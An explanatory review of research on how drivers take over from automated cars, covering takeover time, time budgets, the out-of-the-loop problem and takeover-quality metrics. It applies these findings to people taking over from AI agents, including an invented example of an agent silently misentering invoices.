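# What research on automated driving suggests for measuring how well people take over from AI agents

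## What happens when a person takes over from an automated system?

A takeover is the moment when a person resumes a task that an automated system was doing, and the process around that moment. Pilots take over from autopilots, plant operators from process controllers, and drivers from cars that steer themselves. People now also take over from AI agents, which are software systems built on an AI model that carry out a task in many steps, such as browsing the web, editing files or writing code. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers in cars. This research is relevant to AI agents because drivers can take back control quickly and then drive badly, so a test that only times a takeover misses how well the person performs afterwards.

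### How a driver takes back control

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed, and the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does the driving while the feature is on, and the driver has no duty to monitor it, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group. But a licensed driver must stay available to resume driving, because the car may issue a takeover request, a signal that the person must take control. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, gives the example of a car driving itself in congested freeway traffic when it meets emergency crews who are sending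 everyone off at the exit after a crash. The car issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat resumes driving.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) lays out the steps of a takeover in rough order. The driver stops what she was doing, looks up at the centre of the road, and puts her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals. Then she makes a first significant input to the controls. She carries out the manoeuvre the situation demands, such as a lane change, and takes some time to steady the car until she is driving normally.

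Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control action. ISO's definition ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", which Liang and colleagues found researchers interpret in two ways. Some use the first physical sign of re-engagement, such as hands on the wheel or the press of a button that switches to manual mode. Others use the first conscious steering or braking input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its range. If a driver grips the wheel at 1.5 seconds and first steers at 3 seconds, her takeover time could be either figure, depending on the study. Liang and colleagues chose the later marker because drivers get their hands to the wheel in about the same time whatever the scenario, perhaps by reflex, so that interval is a poor measure of how they are dealing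 with the road. The later marker is still only a proxy for deliberate action, since a startled jerk of the wheel can also exceed 2 degrees.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which the review summarises, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Takeover times also tend to have a long tail of slow drivers, which the mean hides.

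The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point at which harm can no longer be avoided. In a car that point is a place on the road, so the budget depends on distance and speed. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 233 metres in the 7 seconds that many experimenters allow. In a 2013 experiment at that speed, Gold and colleagues compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to act with the shorter budget and 2.89 with the longer one, which left them 2.90 and 4.11 seconds before the hazard. The drivers with the longer budget therefore look slower on takeover time, but they had more time left to drive well.

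Liang and colleagues did the same subtraction for the time budgets recommended in a set of earlier studies. On average, drivers first acted 2.65 seconds after the request, and the recommended budget left another 6.00 seconds. Most of the recommended time therefore follows the driver's first action, which is where the measure of takeover time ends. A longer budget is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

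Takeover quality is how well a person performs after taking control, as distinct from how quickly they take it. For example, two drivers who both first steer 2.5 seconds after a request have the same takeover time, even if one has checked the mirror and moves smoothly into a free lane while the other swerves into a lane with a truck in it.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems, requires these systems to be able to stop the car when the driver does not respond.

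### When no request comes

A silent failure is an error that the automated system makes without alerting the person. ISO describes a driver in a construction zone whose Level 2 car follows lane markings that no longer apply. The car issues no takeover request because it has not detected the problem. The driver sees the car drifting the wrong way and overrides the steering. Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, for instance to leave a jammed freeway and look for a faster route.

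Takeover time is hard to measure when a system fails silently, because the timing starts at a takeover request and there isn't one. For a flat tyre, ISO counts the failure, which the driver can feel, as the request. When a failure gives no such sign, the researcher has to choose a starting point. Timing from the error combines how long the person took to notice with how long she took to act, but starting when she noticed leaves out the earlier delay, which probably did the damage.

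### The out-of-the-loop problem

How soon a person notices a problem and how well she handles it depend partly on how closely she was following the task. A person is out of the loop when she has lost track of a task because a machine was doing it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants, with examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. This lack of skill is a particular problem at takeover, because the process is usually already malfunctioning.

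Operators also work from a mental picture of the process, which includes what it is doing, what they have predicted and what they intend to do next. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information. Watching more carefully is a poor remedy, because even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

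*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on practice and earlier studies, while Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea experimentally in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies coded rules to reach decisions, and then made it fail. Lower situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought its most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a problem to passively receiving the answer.

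*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) proposed definitions agreed on by a working group from Europe, North America and Japan. A driver in the loop has physical control of the car and is monitoring the situation. A driver on the loop is monitoring without physical control. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with her hands on the wheel. By that definition, the first touch of the controls does not by itself put her back in the loop, and takeover time can run out before she understands the situation. The group treated the three states as points along a continuum. It also cautioned that people often assumed that more automation impairs a driver's ability to intervene, although there was no concrete evidence for this at the time.

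### How control passes between a person and an AI agent

In a car, either the driver or the automated system mostly controls the steering. Agent software gives people more ways to step in, and these differ in who does the work afterwards.

The lightest form is approval, in which the agent stops before a step, the person says yes or no, and the agent carries on with the work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a product that operates its own virtual computer and asks permission before "actions of consequence". Some products also let users write rules for when the software must ask.

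A pause holds the agent where it is. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who halts a self-parking car while a group of preschoolers walks past. Unlike an emergency stop, which ends the process, a pause lets the automation continue later. With software, it can be hard to say what "halted" means, because actions may already be in progress when the person interrupts. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, an analysis of 22 agentic systems. The software might abort those actions, finish the current step, or need some way to roll back what it has just done.

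Steering means correcting an agent with instructions while it keeps doing the work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) formalises it as an intervention at some control point in the agent's sequence of actions, after which the agent produces a changed sequence, and judges support for this in current coding agents to be weak. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of ways in which such interactions fail, notes that a prohibition typed into a prompt is one request among several that shape what the agent does, and does not physically block anything. A person who steers therefore still depends on the agent to carry out the correction.

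People can also edit the work itself while the agent continues, such as by rewriting a paragraph of a report that the agent is still drafting. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) studies this case, in which people may expect the agent to adopt their edit, continue independently, or leave that part of the task to them. Neither the person nor the agent has exclusive control, so there may be no clear moment of takeover to time.

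In a takeover in the strict sense, the person does the task herself, for example by clicking through web pages or writing code. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software, distinguishes two ways this can begin. A human expert watching the agent can take control on seeing a critical error or an action that may be irreversible, or the agent can request help through a special command, giving the reason and the exact assistance it needs. In both cases, the agent then continues from the changed state of the software. Returning control to the agent is called a handback. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines these events so that they can be counted. An intervention is an unbroken run of steps in which the human acts, and a handback has occurred if the agent takes at least one action afterwards.

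Commercial agents issue takeover requests too. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains that Operator, an earlier browsing agent, hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. ChatGPT agent pauses at a login page and prompts the user to take over the browser. According to OpenAI, it captures no screenshots while the user is in control, which protects passwords but means that screenshots can't show what the user did. A user who fails to respond is in a different position from the Level 3 driver, because the agent can in some cases go ahead without the feedback it requested, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent profile of the product.

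Some actions can't be undone, whatever the interface offers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that undo exists only where designers built the operation to save what is needed to reverse it. In software, this largely determines the time budget for a takeover, which runs out at the first action with a harmful effect that nobody can reverse.

### An invented example: 200 invoices

In this invented case, a clerk at a company that keeps its accounts in dollars gives an AI agent 200 supplier invoices to enter into the accounts system. The agent starts at 1:30 p.m. and enters two a minute. The first 80 are correct. From invoice 81, at 2:10, the layout is different, and the agent misreads the currency column and records every amount as dollars. At 4:00 the system will pay everything on record, and the company cannot recall the payments.

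The clerk has been answering email. At 2:40, as the agent finishes invoice 140, she glances at the screen and sees a euro invoice entered in dollars. Twenty seconds later she has taken over the browser.

This was a silent failure. If the agent had stopped at invoice 81 and asked her to check the column, that would have been a takeover request, with a time budget of an hour and fifty minutes and no wrong entries to repair. Instead, she has an hour and twenty minutes. The 20 seconds cover only the time from noticing to acting, not the half hour in which the errors accumulated.

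The handover point is the exact state of the task's files, records, open pages and history when the clerk takes control. Here, 140 entries are on record, 60 invoices are still to be entered, and there is a log of what the agent did. Of the 60 entries made since the layout changed, 40 are wrong, and the clerk knows about one of them. The other 20 were for dollar invoices and are right by luck. She has to find out where the misreading began and which invoices it affected. She could have known some of this if she had been following along, and some of it may be in the agent's log. The rediscovery cost is the effort a successor spends finding out what the predecessor already knew.

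Recovery is the process of finding and repairing errors after a takeover and resuming normal work. It is judged against the no-takeover baseline, the result the agent would have reached from the same handover point if the clerk had left it alone. The agent might have carried the misreading through to invoice 200, or it might have run a final check, caught the mistake and corrected all the entries before 4:00.

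Suppose the clerk fixes invoice 140, enters the remaining 60 correctly by hand and closes the task at 3:30. She acted within 20 seconds of seeing the problem, but at 4:00 the company pays 39 earlier invoices in the wrong currency.

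## What did driving studies find when they measured control as well as speed?

The clerk in the invoice example acted within 20 seconds of seeing a problem, but her company still paid the wrong amounts. Similarly, driving experiments, mostly run in simulators for safety, have found fairly consistently that taking control quickly does not guarantee good driving afterwards. Their results are less consistent about what makes drivers perform well after taking over.

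### Taking control and avoiding the crash

Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming back into the loop*, put 75 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds and varied how much they could see while the car drove itself. One group of 15 had a clear view of the road. Another had the same view but repeated aloud the digits they heard. The "light fog" group saw the road through a translucent grey filter, and the "heavy fog" group saw only an opaque grey screen. The last group answered quiz questions projected onto that screen.

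After 100 seconds the screen cleared and a yellow symbol began to flash. Louw and colleagues called this an uncertainty alert. It was a prompt to watch the road and decide whether to take over, whereas a takeover request tells the driver to do so. Each driver received six of these alerts. After two of them, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later, and a driver who did nothing would hit it in another three seconds. After the other four, the car ahead sped up or changed lane, so there was no collision to avoid.

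Louw and colleagues measured two times, both starting when the screen cleared. Takeover time ended when the driver switched off the automation by pressing a button, turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake. Action time ended when the driver began to steer or brake in a way that was clearly meant to avoid the crash. The researchers needed both because drivers often touched the wheel or brake without taking evasive action, so a driver could turn the wheel more than 2 degrees without responding to the hazard.

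| What drivers saw before the alert | Mean takeover time (s) | Mean action time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 3.70 | 4.95 |
| Clear road, repeating digits | 4.11 | 4.93 |
| Light fog | 4.13 | 4.68 |
| Heavy fog with quiz | 4.39 | 4.96 |
| Heavy fog | 4.53 | 5.10 |

Drivers who had seen less tended to take over later, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The groups did not differ detectably in when they began to avoid the crash. On average, drivers with a clear view took over 0.83 seconds sooner than drivers in heavy fog but began their evasive manoeuvre only 0.15 seconds sooner, so they held the controls for 0.68 seconds longer before starting it.

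Louw and colleagues analysed 124 takeovers, 16 of which ended in a collision. Drivers were more likely to collide if they began the evasive manoeuvre when a crash was already close, but a long takeover time did not predict collisions. The researchers measured closeness to a crash as inverse time to collision, which is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead divided by the gap between them. A car closing at 10 metres per second on another 30 metres ahead has a value of 0.33 per second, so it would hit that car in three seconds at that speed. In every collision, the driver had started to respond after the value passed about 0.3.

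Some drivers responded as late as those who crashed but avoided a collision. The drivers who crashed had only braked, whereas a driver can still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. All 16 collisions happened the first time the car ahead braked. Five drivers responded late the second time too, and Louw and colleagues think the earlier experience probably helped them choose to steer. Drivers in every group turned the wheel or pressed the brake faster when the danger was closer, much as people do in ordinary driving. The drivers who crashed did so because they started late and chose the wrong manoeuvre, not because they were especially clumsy.

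Takeover time may still be weakly linked to crashing. Of the 108 takeovers without a collision, 13 came before the car ahead braked, compared with none of the 16 that ended in a collision. At the same rate, about two of those 16 would have come before the car ahead braked, so the zero could easily be chance. The analysis also leaves out 26 takeovers, including 11 in which the driver braked so hard while steering that the car skidded, so it probably misses some of the worst takeovers.

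Louw and colleagues explain the timing of the evasive manoeuvres by looming, which is when the car ahead appears to grow as the gap closes. Looming gives every driver the same strong cue at about the same moment, however little they saw beforehand. The groups might well have differed if the hazard had lacked such a visible cue.

### Quick hands, worse steering

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, proposed that a driver gets her hands and feet ready while she is still working out what is happening, and that distraction mainly slows her understanding. They sorted 89 drivers by how they divided their glances between the road and another task, and then confronted them with a broken-down vehicle in their lane. Drivers with the riskiest glance patterns got ready to use the controls as quickly as the others, but they reacted late and more often inappropriately.

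Zeeb and colleagues then looked at the driving itself in *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), using data from 79 drivers. While the car drove, some answered an email, some read a business article and some watched a video, while a control group of 11 did no task. The most informative takeover came on a curve where the lane markings had faded. The car gave a takeover request, and its automation switched off after 4 seconds unless the driver had already acted. A gust of wind then pushed the car to the left for 10 seconds, so every driver had to steer.

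The groups did not differ reliably in how soon they put their hands on the wheel or how soon the automation went off. But over the next 10 seconds, drivers who had been reading strayed an average of 0.28 metres from the centre of the lane and those who had been watching a video strayed 0.29 metres, compared with 0.20 metres for the control group. The readers also moved the car sideways more sharply. Nobody crashed, and an extra 8 or 9 centimetres is not much on a motorway lane, but a test that measured only how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel would have missed these differences.

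The evidence that distracted drivers took control just as quickly is weaker than the evidence about their steering. The difference in when the automation went off narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). More than a third of the drivers let the 4 seconds run out, so they all had the same time, which may have hidden a real delay. Among those who acted sooner, video watchers took 3.02 seconds and the control group took 1.86. With so few drivers in the control group, Zeeb and colleagues could only have detected large effects.

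The email writers did no worse than the control group on any measure. But drivers rated email the most distracting of the three tasks, at about 16 on a 20-point scale, and video the least, at about 10. Asking people how distracted they felt would therefore have identified the wrong group as impaired. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that writing keeps drivers alert while watching a video makes them passive, but they concede that this doesn't explain why drivers with nothing to do steered best.

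Takeovers can also become slower and worse at the same time. In *Why is steering not the same as braking?*, Zeeb and colleagues tested 95 drivers in time-critical situations. Drivers read or proofread a text on a tablet that was either handheld or mounted. Holding the tablet made them slower and their driving worse, more so when they had to steer than when they had to brake. Takeover time captures the delay caused by a task that occupies the hands, but it is less good at detecting the effects of one that occupies only the mind.

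In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues did not let their 16 drivers choose when to take over. The car was driving through a motorway jam at 40 mph when it announced that it would hand over in either 5 or 50 seconds. The jam then cleared. Over the next minute, drivers averaged 63.9 mph after the long notice and 60.7 mph after the short one. Pampel and colleagues interpreted the higher speed as a faster adjustment to the open road. The difference in speed had largely disappeared by the end of the minute.

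The lane-keeping result in that experiment was the opposite of Zeeb's. Drivers who had played Tetris during the automated stretch held a steady line from the start, while those who had not took up to 25 seconds to settle after the short notice. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept people alert, or that the idle drivers may have been tugging at the wheel to switch the automation off. Sixteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the lane-keeping figures for the whole minute did not differ. An earlier study that Pampel and colleagues cite found that drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. Zeeb and colleagues observed drivers for only 10 seconds, so how much of a bad takeover researchers see may depend on how long they observe.

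### Five seconds or seven

The 2013 experiment in which drivers acted sooner with a 5-second budget than with a 7-second one also recorded what they did next. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had drivers play a visual game on a screen while their car followed another on a three-lane freeway. The car in front then swerved aside to reveal an accident blocking the lane. Drivers could move into the empty middle lane or make an emergency stop. Gold and colleagues compared 28 of these drivers with 13 people who met the same accident while driving manually.

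Braking was more common with the shorter time budget. Gold and colleagues treat braking as a sign that the driver lacked the time or understanding to change lanes and was trying to gain time. Three drivers with 5 seconds were overwhelmed and made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. None of the manual drivers with 7 seconds had to brake.

Drivers in both groups used the side mirror and the indicator fairly often, but only a minority looked over their shoulders to check the blind spot. Mirror glances and shoulder checks were both less common on the 5-second budget. No one crashed, because Gold and colleagues had left the middle lane empty, but they note that there could have been accidents in both groups if a car had been in the blind spot. Only the missing shoulder checks revealed this risk.

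They also measured how hard drivers braked and swerved, using the peak combined acceleration. With 5 seconds' warning, drivers taking over averaged 6.81 m/s² and manual drivers averaged 2.89. With 7 seconds, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78. Both differences between takeover and manual drivers were statistically significant, but the difference between the 5-second and 7-second takeovers was not. The popular summary of this experiment, that less time makes drivers faster but worse, is therefore supported mostly by the braking and the checks.

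Drivers who took over with 7 seconds' warning still had about 4.1 seconds left when they first acted. Manual drivers with a 5-second warning had about 3.8 seconds left, excluding one driver who changed lanes before the accident came into view. The drivers who took over had slightly more time but still drove much more violently, so the extra time did not make up for having been out of the loop. The manual groups were tiny, though, with five drivers in one and eight in the other.

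*Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) reports a simulator study with time budgets of 3, 6 and 9 seconds and describes takeover as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A driver who waits starts from a worse position because the hazard is nearer, but she may be using the time to look around, which can make the manoeuvre better. Takeover time alone can't distinguish a driver who is checking her mirrors from one who is still putting down her phone.

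### Drivers who saw the hazard and hit it

Most of these experiments made drivers look away from the road. Victor and colleagues' *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) covers drivers who were looking straight at the hazard. On a test track, 106 drivers had to supervise their cars' automation, which worked very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

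Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 28% of drivers (21 of 76) still crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, the drivers presumably expected it to deal with the object.

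By the definitions of Merat's working group, these drivers were on the loop rather than out of it, and their hands were already on the wheel. Any measure of readiness based on eyes and hands would have rated them as ready. But they did not realize that they had to handle this situation themselves, and no sensor in the car records whether a driver has realized this.

### What predicts speed and what predicts quality

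Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to separate drivers' situation awareness from their spare capacity. Spare capacity is what a driver can do minus what the task demands, so it shrinks when traffic is heavy or the driver is tired. In a simulator at Delft, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre and a memory task at three levels of difficulty. They had 7 seconds each time to change lanes around a collision ahead. After exclusions, 466 takeovers remained.

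A model predicted each measure of performance from the driver's age, experience and driving style. The table shows how much the prediction error fell when the model also had data on awareness or on spare capacity. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| What the model predicted | Adding awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the manual-mode button | 9.2% | 2.8%* |
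| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2%* |
| Time to first conscious control input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4%* | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.7%* | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6%* | 13.1% |
| Closest approach to a collision, in seconds | none* | 3.0%* |

In general, awareness better predicted how quickly drivers responded, and spare capacity better predicted the quality of their control. The exception is takeover time, in the third row, which spare capacity predicted better. The data therefore separate reflexes, such as pressing a button or looking up, from anything that needs a decision. This fits Zeeb's account, in which drivers get their hands ready while they are still working out what is happening.

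Drivers with less spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more sharply. Neither factor helped to predict how close a driver came to colliding, which is the measure nearest to an actual crash and the one this experiment explains least. Age and total distance driven mattered most for that measure.

Drivers rated their spare capacity after each takeover, in a questionnaire that asked how well they could react, adjust their speed and change lanes. Someone who had just swerved badly would therefore give herself low marks. Adding spare capacity cut the error in predicting how satisfied drivers were with their own performance by 37%, but some of that improvement is probably because drivers gave the same answer twice. The eye-tracking measures avoid this problem, but they include glances made during the manoeuvre itself. The experiment by Liang and colleagues therefore shows that spare capacity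 and smooth driving were associated, but not that one produces the other.

### How much time is enough?

Pooled analyses agree that the time budget affects takeovers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined experiments on Level 3 cars. According to Shi and Bengler (2022), it tested the effects of the time budget, doing another task, and the information the car gives the driver during the takeover. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues cites it among the studies that found that the budget significantly affects both takeover time and how the takeover turns out.

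Much of the pooled evidence, however, covers only speed. The 2019 meta-analysis behind the 2.72-second average covered mean takeover times from 129 studies, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a page by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. Martens and Zhang, two of its authors, note in their 2020 slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the meta-analysis did not look at takeover quality. They also call collisions outliers in the distribution of takeover times, which suggests that the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. In Louw's experiment, slow takeovers did not predict crashes, though 16 collisions is a small sample.

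The 2026 review proposes a curve shaped like an upside-down U to connect these findings. If a driver's time budget is shorter than the time she needs to take over, the outcome is poor because she overreacts or crashes. As the budget grows past her takeover time, she has time to understand the scene and the outcome improves. The outcome eventually peaks, then slowly worsens as the budget grows further.

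Liang and colleagues drew this curve from their reading of the studies and did not fit it to data. They call for simulator experiments to test it, with time budgets ranging from far too short to far too long. The vertical axis combines safety, smooth driving, comfort and the driver's own opinion, which may not change together. The studies they cite for the right-hand side mostly found that takeovers stop getting safer when budgets are very long. The decline comes from wasted time, boredom and requests so early that they look like false alarms. A curve for crash avoidance alone might rise and then flatten out.

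One study tested takeover time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and settled on 10 seconds as safe and efficient, while older participants in another preferred 45 seconds to 15. The right budget also depends on speed. A 7-second budget suited drivers at 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

The takeover buffer is the extra time a designer adds to the predicted takeover time when setting the budget. Arithmetically, it equals the time a driver has left after she first acts, but the designer has to choose it before knowing how fast the driver will be. The review concludes that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time, based on the averages given earlier of 2.65 seconds to act and 6.00 seconds left over.

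That ratio is a rough average over ten different studies. In individual studies it ranges from about 1.3 to 3.9, and only four of the ten fall between two and three. In eight of the ten, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tried, and in two of those eight they had tried only one. They might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them, so the ten studies provide little evidence about when extra time stops helping.

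In one experiment in the review, which tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit the researchers had set in advance. Drivers on Gold's 7-second budget had about 4 seconds left, yet they drove roughly three times as hard as people who had never let go of the wheel. A buffer long enough to prevent most crashes may therefore be too short for people to drive normally.

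### Do the results hold on real roads?

The closest thing to a direct comparison of simulators and real cars concerns takeover time. Liang and colleagues compared the 2.72-second average with the 1.14-second average across 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. They take the gap as a sign that simulators and real cars can give quite different times. But the gap may have little to do with simulators, because the drivers also differ. Drivers in manufacturers' test fleets are usually trained staff who are watching the road, while the typical simulator volunteer is playing a game on a tablet when the alarm sounds.

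Simulators also distort results. Gold and colleagues warn that their acceleration figures come from a simulated car and may differ from those in a real one. Volunteers also know that they are in an experiment, as Martens and Zhang note, and that nothing on the screen can hurt them, so Pampel and colleagues expect more realistic responses on real roads.

Practice is probably the larger problem. A volunteer may take over several times in half an hour, while the driver of a reliable car might go months between requests. In the Delft experiment, each request came within a minute of the start of a session. All of Louw's collisions happened at the first emergency, and in three-quarters of them the driver had not yet done the experiment's manual drive, which included braking cars. Zeeb's drivers got faster at looking up and grasping the wheel after their first takeover, especially those who had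 never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. An average over repeated trials therefore probably makes drivers look better prepared than they would be for a rare takeover on the road.

There is much less evidence from real cars about what happens after the driver takes control. The manufacturers' figures cover only time. The test-track crashes involved drivers who had ridden in real cars for half an hour without incident, and they suggest that misplaced trust is dangerous outside the simulator too. Simulators are still the main source for finer differences, such as Zeeb's 8 or 9 centimetres of lane position or the missed shoulder checks in Gold's experiment.

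## How do driving researchers score a takeover, and what is wrong with the scores?

The driving studies described so far each chose their own measures, which makes their results hard to combine. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers, all of which reported at least one measure of time and one of quality. The most common quality measure, how much the car's position in its lane varies, appeared in only 19 of them. In a 2026 review, Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how a takeover turns out and found no agreed criterion for choosing among them. They warn that studies using different indicators can reach opposite conclusions.

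### Timing each stage

Cao and colleagues divide a takeover into three stages: orientation, when the driver turns her attention to the road; initialization, when she makes her first inputs; and execution, when she carries out the manoeuvre. Thirty of the papers timed how long drivers took to switch off the automation and 25 timed the first manoeuvre, but only 3 timed the end of a lane change.

Timing each stage of a takeover separately reveals more than a single takeover time. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 drivers in a simulator for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. After a very distracting task, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have glanced at the mirror and the speedometer, which Kuehn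 and colleagues treat as signs that a driver is aware of the traffic situation. Many therefore probably drove for several seconds before they knew what was beside them.

In the Delft experiment, drivers with longer takeover times generally checked their side mirrors more extensively, as Liang and colleagues found. This supports the idea that some slow drivers use the time to look around.

Takeover times also depend on when researchers stop the clock. Cao and colleagues list ten studies that each used a different endpoint. Steering thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees of wheel movement, and braking thresholds from 0.036% to 10% of pedal travel. In *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres* (Happee, Gold and colleagues, 2017), the braking threshold also affected whether drivers counted as having braked at all. Of 243 recorded manoeuvres, 188 included braking if any pressure qualified,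 152 with a 10% threshold and 96 with a 30% threshold.

Researchers often call a takeover safe if takeover time is shorter than the time budget. Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2024) object in *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* that a driver can act in time and still brake too weakly to avoid a crash. They propose two longer intervals. The "time to control" runs until the driver no longer needs to brake to avoid the vehicle ahead. The "safe time budget" runs until the last moment before a collision, including any time left after the automation reaches its limit.

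A driver who first brakes 3 seconds into a 7-second budget passes the usual test. She fails the new one if she brakes so gently that she would need 10 seconds to match the speed of the car ahead but would hit it after 9. Papadimitriou and colleagues tried their measures in a computer simulation of traffic, without human drivers, and identified dangerous conflicts and virtual crashes that the usual test missed.

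### Measuring the driving itself

Cao and colleagues sort measures of takeover quality into five groups: margins of time or distance, speed, lane position, steering, and braking. The best-known margin is time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Researchers usually report the smallest value during the takeover, which has the advantage of registering near misses. According to a handbook cited by Happee and colleagues, drivers in practice can no longer swerve clear when the time to collision is below 1 second, and they feel no danger at 2.5 seconds.

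However, the smallest time to collision depends on when the researcher stops measuring. A driver who is changing lanes stops heading for the obstacle once she has turned the car enough, but the whole front of the car enters the new lane only later. Happee and colleagues calculated the measure both ways and found that stopping at the earlier point gave values 1.5 seconds higher on average, enough to make a dangerous-looking takeover look comfortable. They prefer the later point because it is less sensitive to small movements of the wheel. Both versions covered only the obstacle ahead, because there was too little data on other vehicles, so neither would show a near miss with a car in the next lane.

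Peak acceleration and peak steering angle measure how violently the driver manoeuvred. Acceleration near the limit of the tyres' grip means the car is close to skidding. But many of these measures overlap. Across the 243 manoeuvres, peak combined acceleration, which is supposed to reflect both braking and swerving, correlated at 0.96 with peak braking but not significantly with the hardest swerve. Gold used combined acceleration to compare drivers who took over with drivers who had been driving throughout, and some of the 243 manoeuvres come from his experiment. The large difference he found therefore probably reflects braking more than steering.

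Lane position suits a task like Zeeb's, in which drivers had to hold the car steady on a curve. It is a poor measure of an evasive manoeuvre, because a perfect lane change moves the car sideways by a full lane (3.5 metres in Happee's data). Happee and colleagues instead measured how much room drivers left when passing the obstacle and how far they overshot the centre of the new lane. But overshoot is ambiguous, because drivers may swing wide on purpose to clear the obstacle sooner.

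Collisions are too rare to distinguish most groups of drivers. In Happee's data, 4 of the 166 takeovers from automation ended in a collision, compared with none of the 77 manoeuvres by people who had been driving manually, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .3). A collision count also gives every collision the same weight, though two of the four drivers had already stopped in front of the obstacle and hit it while pulling around it at low speed.

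### Asking observers and drivers

*Rating of take over performance in conditionally automated driving* points out that reaction times and driving data assess parts of a takeover separately, not the whole event. The study instead used the Take-Over Controllability (TOC) rating to grade 66 drivers in a simulator. Trained raters watch video of the driver and the road and combine what they see, from lane keeping to signalling, into one grade. They can mark a driver down for cutting in on another car even if the data from her own car look fine. However, the grade depends on judgement and requires trained raters.

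Researchers also ask drivers directly. After each takeover, Liang and colleagues asked the Delft drivers how satisfied they were with their performance, whether they had worried about an accident, and how many seconds, up to 10, they would add to or subtract from the time they had been given. The answers to the last question depended mainly on the driver's characteristics, of which gender mattered most. Adding data on awareness or spare capacity to a model based on these characteristics did not significantly improve its predictions. Drivers who wanted more time tended to be older, male and less patient, and to rate their own driving highly despite having driven less.

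Drivers' sense of danger can also differ from the actual danger. Using data on drivers' spare capacity cut the error in predicting how worried they were by 26%, but barely helped to predict how close they came to a collision. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers' ratings did not match their recorded driving, and note that few researchers have studied this. Part of the problem may be the questions drivers are asked. Roche (2021) found that no validated scale existed for drivers' ratings of how critical a takeover situation was, so tested two candidates with 25 people.

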